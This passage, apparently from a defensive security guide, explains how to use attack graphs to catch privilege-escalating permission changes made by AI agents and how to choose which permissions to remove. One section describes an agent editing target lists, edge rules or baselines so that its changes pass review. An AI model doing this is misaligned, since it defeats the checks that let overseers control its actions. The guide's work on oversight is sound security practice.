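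These rates are invented, and the tests above provide no real ones. A company could estimate its own false-alarm rate by running the tool on a few months of past changes and investigating a sample of the alarms. A false alarm may be a path that an attacker couldn't use, or a usable path that the company intended, such as an administrator's access to a new server.

Even if most of the graph's alarms are false, it can still be better than a semantic diff. Barrak and colleagues estimated that 14.2% of undisclosed agent requests broadened permissions. At that rate, a semantic diff would flag about 1,420 of the 10,000 changes. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 237 hours, compared with 35 hours for the graph's 209 alarms. The diff would flag all ten harmful changes if each one was a new grant, but unlike the graph, it wouldn't show what those grants combined with.

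False alarms also tend to share causes, which the formula doesn't include. If a single wrong edge rule produces 150 of the 200 false alarms, an engineer can remove all 150 by correcting that rule. The team should therefore record which edge caused each false alarm.

### Weakening that adds no edge

Some changes make a system less safe without altering who can gain access to what, so they leave exposure and privilege reach unchanged. A saturated exposure score is a different limit, because in that case the change does add an edge to the graph.

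For example, an agent might cut the time a company keeps its logs from a year to a week. No principal gains access to anything, so the graph stays the same. A semantic diff of the access policies also shows no change, because they allow the same requests as before. But investigators who discover a break-in after a month would have no record of how it began. A line diff shows the change clearly, as one number replacing another.

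Whether the change looks bad also depends on the checker. Barrak and colleagues searched for settings that waste computing resources, including long or unlimited log retention. By that measure, the agent's change is an improvement. Their human reviewers noted that some projects keep logs for a year because compliance rules require it. An agent told to reduce storage costs may not know about those rules.

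Weaker encryption usually adds no edge either. If a company stops encrypting a disk or allows an outdated method of encrypting network traffic, principals keep the same permissions, but somebody who steals the disk or intercepts the traffic can read more. But if reading a file requires permission to use its encryption key, removing the encryption gives access to principals who could reach the file but not the key. A graph that includes key permissions should show this access as a new edge.

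In haitmg.pl's test, PMapper also missed both paths that involved removing a second login factor. According to the author, removing one makes an attack possible but isn't an escalation by itself. It makes a stolen password more useful without giving the account any new rights.

Such weaknesses are common enough to matter. Of the findings in Shaw's study that fitted a standard security category, 4,554 concerned networking, 2,849 identity and access, 2,149 logging and monitoring, and 2,140 encryption. An attack graph would miss most of the logging and encryption findings, which make up 37% of those categorized. The true share could be higher or lower, because another 27,111 findings fitted no category.

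Scanners that read configuration files, such as Checkov and Trivy, are better suited to these settings. Before anyone applies a change, they can check from a single file that a log is on and a disk is encrypted. A company can also keep a short list of protective settings with a minimum value for each, and send any change that goes below a minimum to a person. This works for log retention because cutting it from a year to a week weakens logging regardless of what else the configuration contains.

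Log retention belongs at the top of that list because analysts need the change logs to trace a new path to its causes. The company should keep those logs for at least the time between its baseline and its latest snapshot.

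## Decide which changes to hold, undo or accept

A company can check for new attack paths before it makes a change, soon afterwards, or at a periodic review. Checking earlier leaves an intruder less time to use a new path, but to check before the change, the company has to predict the resulting configuration.

### When to check

Before deployment, software can apply a proposed change to a copy of the latest snapshot and search for new paths. In the build server example, this would stop change 3, which completed the developers' route to role A, before anyone could use that route. The checks mostly require computing time. If each one rebuilt a large AWS graph in 15 minutes, checking an agent's 200 changes a month would take 50 hours. Updating the existing graph would be much faster.

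Checking several proposals against the same snapshot can miss a path. Suppose change 1 is already in place, and an agent proposes change 2 while a cloud engineer proposes change 3. Both pass, because neither completes the path without the other. The software therefore has to check proposals one at a time and include every change it has already approved in each check.

A scan after deployment uses the real configuration. It can also catch new logins, changes people made by hand, and access that a product grants by default, as ESXi did for any group named "ESX Admins". But it finds harmful changes only after they take effect. If the company collects data once a day, a harmful change made at a random time stays in place for 12 hours on average before the next collection, and then until somebody notices the alarm and undoes it. Starting a collection whenever an agent finishes a batch of permission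 changes would shorten the delay.

A monthly or quarterly review compares the latest snapshot with a fixed baseline. It can catch permissions that nobody uses any more and growth that is too gradual to set off the other checks. It takes the most staff time, because people have to decide whether each permission is still needed. A path may also have been open for months before the review finds it.

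A company that can run only one of these checks should probably start with the scan after deployment. It covers changes from every source, and the company needs the same data to simulate changes later.

### Rules for holding a change

The rules can be stricter for some targets. *Securing Sideways* (2025), a paper on dividing Active Directory into tiers, includes the machines used to manage Tier 0 in Tier 0 itself. Tier 1 contains shared business systems, and Tier 2 contains what ordinary users work with, such as laptops.

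The simplest rule for Tier 0 is to hold any change that opens a new path. The rule should also cover new routes for accounts that are already exposed. Otherwise it would allow change 4, which gives the build server a direct route to A.

This rule works well when few accounts have a path to the domain. But if every employee's account already has one, the rule would hold the creation of every new employee account, because each one inherits the same path. Until the company removes that path, the rule can exempt accounts that only join a group whose path is already recorded.

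Holding changes can also delay urgent work. Suppose a payment system fails at 3 a.m., and the agent's repair needs a permission that opens an attack path to the domain. Waiting until morning could do more harm than leaving that path open for a few hours. The company could let the person on call approve the permission for four hours and have software remove it when the time is up.

For less critical targets, the company can allow a limited rise in the number of accounts with a path to them. For example, it might let up to 20 more employees, but no contractors, gain a path to its source code each quarter. The limit has to apply to the quarter's total, not to each change. Because the limit only counts accounts, it would let through a dangerous path for three people without review and hold a harmless one for 25.

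If a held change is necessary, a named person who is responsible for the target should accept the risk. Whoever requested the access benefits from it but may not be harmed by a break-in. BloodHound Enterprise, made by SpecterOps, lets users accept a known risk instead of fixing it. Since most alarms may be false, the request to accept a risk should show the whole attack path so that false alarms can be dismissed faster.

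The record of an exception should include the responsible set, the number of accounts that can use the path, and an expiry date. If somebody accepts a path for 40 accounts and a later change extends it to 400, the other 360 need a new decision. To stop repeated alarms, the software should silence only the alarm for the accepted path. It has to keep the accepted edges in the graph, because if it deleted them, it would miss any new path that ran through them.

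When an exception expires, the software can either remove the permission or ask the owner to renew it. Automatic removal ends exceptions that everyone has forgotten, but it could break a yearly payroll job that depends on one. A warning two weeks earlier reduces this risk. But if renewing takes one click, people may renew everything, so the warning should show whether the permission has been used since the last approval.

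### Settings the agent must not edit

An agent that can edit the checks can pass any of them. If it removes the payroll database from the target list, every path to the database disappears from the results. Switching off the rule that draws login edges hides other paths, and moving the baseline to today makes last month's growth look normal. An agent might do this without bad intent. For example, an agent told to get a failing deployment through might decide that an entry in the target list is a mistake and correct it.

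People should therefore control the target list, edge rules, baseline, exceptions and change log through accounts that the agent can't use. Removing the agent's direct write access may not be enough, because an agent that administers the server running the analysis could change the files there. To check for this, the company can add that server and its administrators' accounts to the target set and confirm that they are all outside the agent's privilege reach.

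The drawback of this separation is that a new critical system stays off the target list until a person adds it. The company could let agents add targets but not remove them. A mistaken addition would then cause extra alarms instead of hiding a path.

### Choose which permissions to remove

The newest change is easy to find and little may depend on it yet, but undoing it may not close every route. Undoing change 4, for example, leaves the route through the deployment role open. The newest change may also support current work, while the same path relies on a permission left over from a project that ended years ago.

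Choke points, where many paths converge, are another place to look. BloodHound Enterprise draws a simplified graph of them and shows how many principals each category of finding exposes. In Dark Reading's *Why Choke-Point Analysis Is Essential in Active Directory Security* (2021), a penetration tester calls mapping and ranking choke points one of the most practical ways to secure Active Directory. However, closing a choke point protects only the accounts that have no other route.

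The smallest cut, or minimum cut, accounts for the other routes, but it treats all edges as equally easy to remove. In the build server example, if the developers get their access through one group, the minimum cut is that group's access to the server. Removing this one edge would stop 120 people from building software.

The analyst can instead give each edge a cost and look for the cheapest cut. The calculation is the same as before, except that each pipe's capacity is now the cost of removing the edge. Suppose it would take 200 hours of work to replace change 1, six hours to replace change 2, two hours for change 3 and one hour for change 4:

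| Changes undone | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours |
| 2 and 4 | 7 hours |
| 3 and 4 | 3 hours |

The cheapest cut undoes changes 3 and 4, although it removes more edges than undoing change 1 would.

The analyst can give an infinite weight to permissions that work depends on, so that they are cut only when there is no other way to close the path. If every possible cut has an infinite weight, the company can't close the path by removing permissions alone, but it may be able to reorganise the work. For example, it could move the installation jobs and their permissions to a second server that only five release engineers can use, which would reduce the number of exposed accounts from 120 to five.

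### When there is time for only a few repairs

A computer can quickly find the complete cut that takes the least work, even in a large graph. Finding the best use of a few removals is much harder when the company lacks the resources for a complete cut. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an administrator who needs an hour to audit and remove each edge, and so can remove eight in a working day.

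Choosing the best single removal at each step can fail, as Guo and colleagues showed in 2021 with a small graph. The graph could represent three employees in a group that administers two servers, with a domain administrator logged in on both. The logins have to stay, and there is time for only two removals. Removing the group's rights on only one server protects no one, because the other server still provides a path. The step-by-step method therefore removes one employee from the group and then another, which leaves the third with a path. Removing the group's rights on both servers would have protected all three.

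In the 2022 version of the problem, each edge has some chance of failing when an attacker tries to use it. The attacker can start from any of several points, knows which edges the defender has blocked, and takes the path most likely to succeed. The defender tries to make that path's chance of success as low as possible. The problem is NP-hard even if all attack paths are short.

Guo and colleagues make the problem manageable by using how real directories are structured. Active Directory tends to follow the organisation chart, so its graph resembles a tree. Extra edges represent exceptions, such as a personnel officer who needs data on a marketing computer. From most nodes, an attacker has only one useful next step. On a stretch without branches, the defender never needs to block more than one edge, and the removable edge nearest the target is always good enough. The program can therefore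 treat the stretch as a single edge and solve a much smaller problem exactly.

They tested this on three artificial directories, with 20 starting points in each. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success after the defender blocked five or ten edges:

| Nodes in graph | Step by step, 5 edges | Exact, 5 edges | Step by step, 10 edges | Exact, 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,015 | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |
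| 5,997 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |

In the largest graph, going from five removals to ten didn't improve the step-by-step method's result, but it cut the attacker's chance of success by more than two thirds when the program chose all the removals together. The exact calculation took a tenth of a second or less. Another exact method, based on a more standard measure of how tree-like a graph is, took over four hours on that graph with five removals and couldn't finish with ten.

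The speed may not carry over to real networks. In the 5,997-node graph used for the 2021 paper, only 339 nodes could reach the domain administrators. A network in which most users have a path would require much more calculation. Agents that grant many exceptions between departments would also make a directory less like a tree.

A defender can also block edges by monitoring them, and can choose at random which ones to watch. With enough capacity to monitor five edges, random monitoring lowered the attacker's chance of success in the 5,997-node graph from 48% to about 34%, even though the attacker knew how likely each edge was to be monitored. This could help with permissions that a company can't remove.

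Zhang, Ward and Nguyen's *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs* describes algorithms with a different goal, disconnecting as many starting accounts as possible with a limited number of removals. This directly lowers exposure, so it suits a company worried about an intruder who phishes a random employee. Minimising the best path's chance of success suits a company that expects the attacker to choose where to start.

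### Ask administrators which permissions can go

All of these programs need to know which edges a company can remove, and often nobody has a list. *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, presented at the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025) proposes software that asks an administrator instead. The software shows the administrator one attack path at a time, and the administrator picks one edge on it to remove. It then chooses the next path, and stops when no paths remain or it has shown the maximum number allowed. It aims to show as few paths as possible on average.

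To plan ahead, the software needs to predict the answers. It gives each edge a score for how likely it is to be safe to remove, and assumes that

chance of choosing an edge = its score ÷ total score of all edges on the path

If a path has three edges with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the administrator chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%.

Finding the best sequence of questions was practical only for tiny graphs of up to 17 nodes. Ngo's 2026 thesis compares six faster methods. In one, each question is about the path whose answer should close the most other paths. Another does the same but considers only the shortest paths, and a third favours paths likely to lose an edge of the minimum cut. Two use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The last, DPR, takes a few promising paths and works out what could happen over the next four questions.

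DPR had the best average rank, but the differences were small. On artificial graphs of about 1,000 to 10,000 nodes, it needed 3.6 to 4.6 questions on average. On a real organisation's directory with 125,444 nodes, it averaged 17.5 questions with a limit of 20, and 18.6 with a limit of 30. With the limit of 30, the shortest-path method did slightly better, and all six methods' averages were within a third of a question of one another. A company would therefore lose very little by using a simple method.

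The real directory's minimum cut had eight edges, so perfect answers would have closed every path in eight questions. The simulated administrator took 18 or 19 because the edges that seemed safest to remove were often not part of a minimum cut. At an hour per removal, that would take more than two working days.

Ngo also compared DPR with earlier software that asks about one edge at a time and lets the administrator keep it. With a limit of ten questions, DPR closed every path in 90% to 98% of trials on three artificial graphs, compared with 19% to 28% for the earlier software. The comparison's design favours DPR, because the simulated administrator has to remove an edge from every path and can't answer that all the edges on a path are necessary. No real administrators took part, so the tests don't show how often people would give that answer.

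Another program in the thesis does allow for permissions that have to stay. It queries edges one at a time and stops when it finds either a set of removable edges that cuts every attack path or a path made entirely of necessary edges. In the second case, the company has to reorganise the work or accept the risk.

This program also applies each answer to similar edges. It describes each edge by its risk features, such as whether it gives full control of an object or starts from an inactive account. If the administrator agrees to remove one edge, the program treats every edge with at least the same risks as removable too. The best version needed an average of 4.5 questions between one distant account and one powerful target in the real directory, compared with 12.4 for a simple step-by-step method. These figures aren't comparable with DPR's 17.5, because DPR had to close every path from the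 lowest tier to Tier 0.

The assumption about similar edges can be dangerous. Many companies keep an emergency administrator account that nobody uses unless the normal ones fail. Because it is powerful and inactive, it has more risk features than many accounts whose permissions an administrator would remove. The program could therefore wrongly mark its permissions as removable. It is safer to use these results to choose what to ask the administrator next, and to get a person's approval before removing anything.

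### Check the repair

After a repair, the analyst should rebuild the snapshot with the same software and settings, then search again from every starting principal to the target, because checking only that the removed edge is gone could miss another route. BloodHound may still show a path that depended on a login until the old login edge expires.

The analyst next checks whether people and programs can still do their work without the permission. The analyst can list who used it in recent months, rerun the jobs that relied on it, and keep the old setting in case somebody has to restore it. A job that runs once a year may not appear in recent logs, so the analyst needs to tell its owner about the change. The agent also needs this information. If its next deployment fails for lack of the permission, the agent may grant the permission again, and the check before deployment has to catch that.

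Credentials issued before the repair may still work. When a user logs in to a Windows domain, the domain controller issues a ticket that lists the user's groups and lasts ten hours by default. Removing the user from a group doesn't change existing tickets, so the user may keep the group's access until the tickets expire.

On AWS, whether a repair affects open sessions depends on which policy the company changes. AWS checks each request against the role's current permissions, so removing a permission from the deployment role also affects sessions that are already open, usually within seconds or minutes. But if the company only edits the role's trust policy so that the build server can't assume the role, an existing session keeps working until it expires, which can take up to 12 hours. An administrator can block the session sooner by adding a denial for sessions that began before a certain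 time. The analyst should test the repair with an old session as well as a new one.

Some stolen credentials last much longer. If an intruder has used DCSync to copy the domain's password data, removing the GetChangesAll permission prevents another copy but leaves the first one usable. The company has to change the passwords, including the one for the account that protects the domain's login tickets. That password has to be changed twice, because the domain also accepts that account's previous password.

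If the logs show that an intruder used the path, the company also has to look for anything the intruder left behind, such as a new administrator account. *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0*, a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), covers investigation and eviction separately, and its eviction steps include making sure no Tier 0 machine is compromised.
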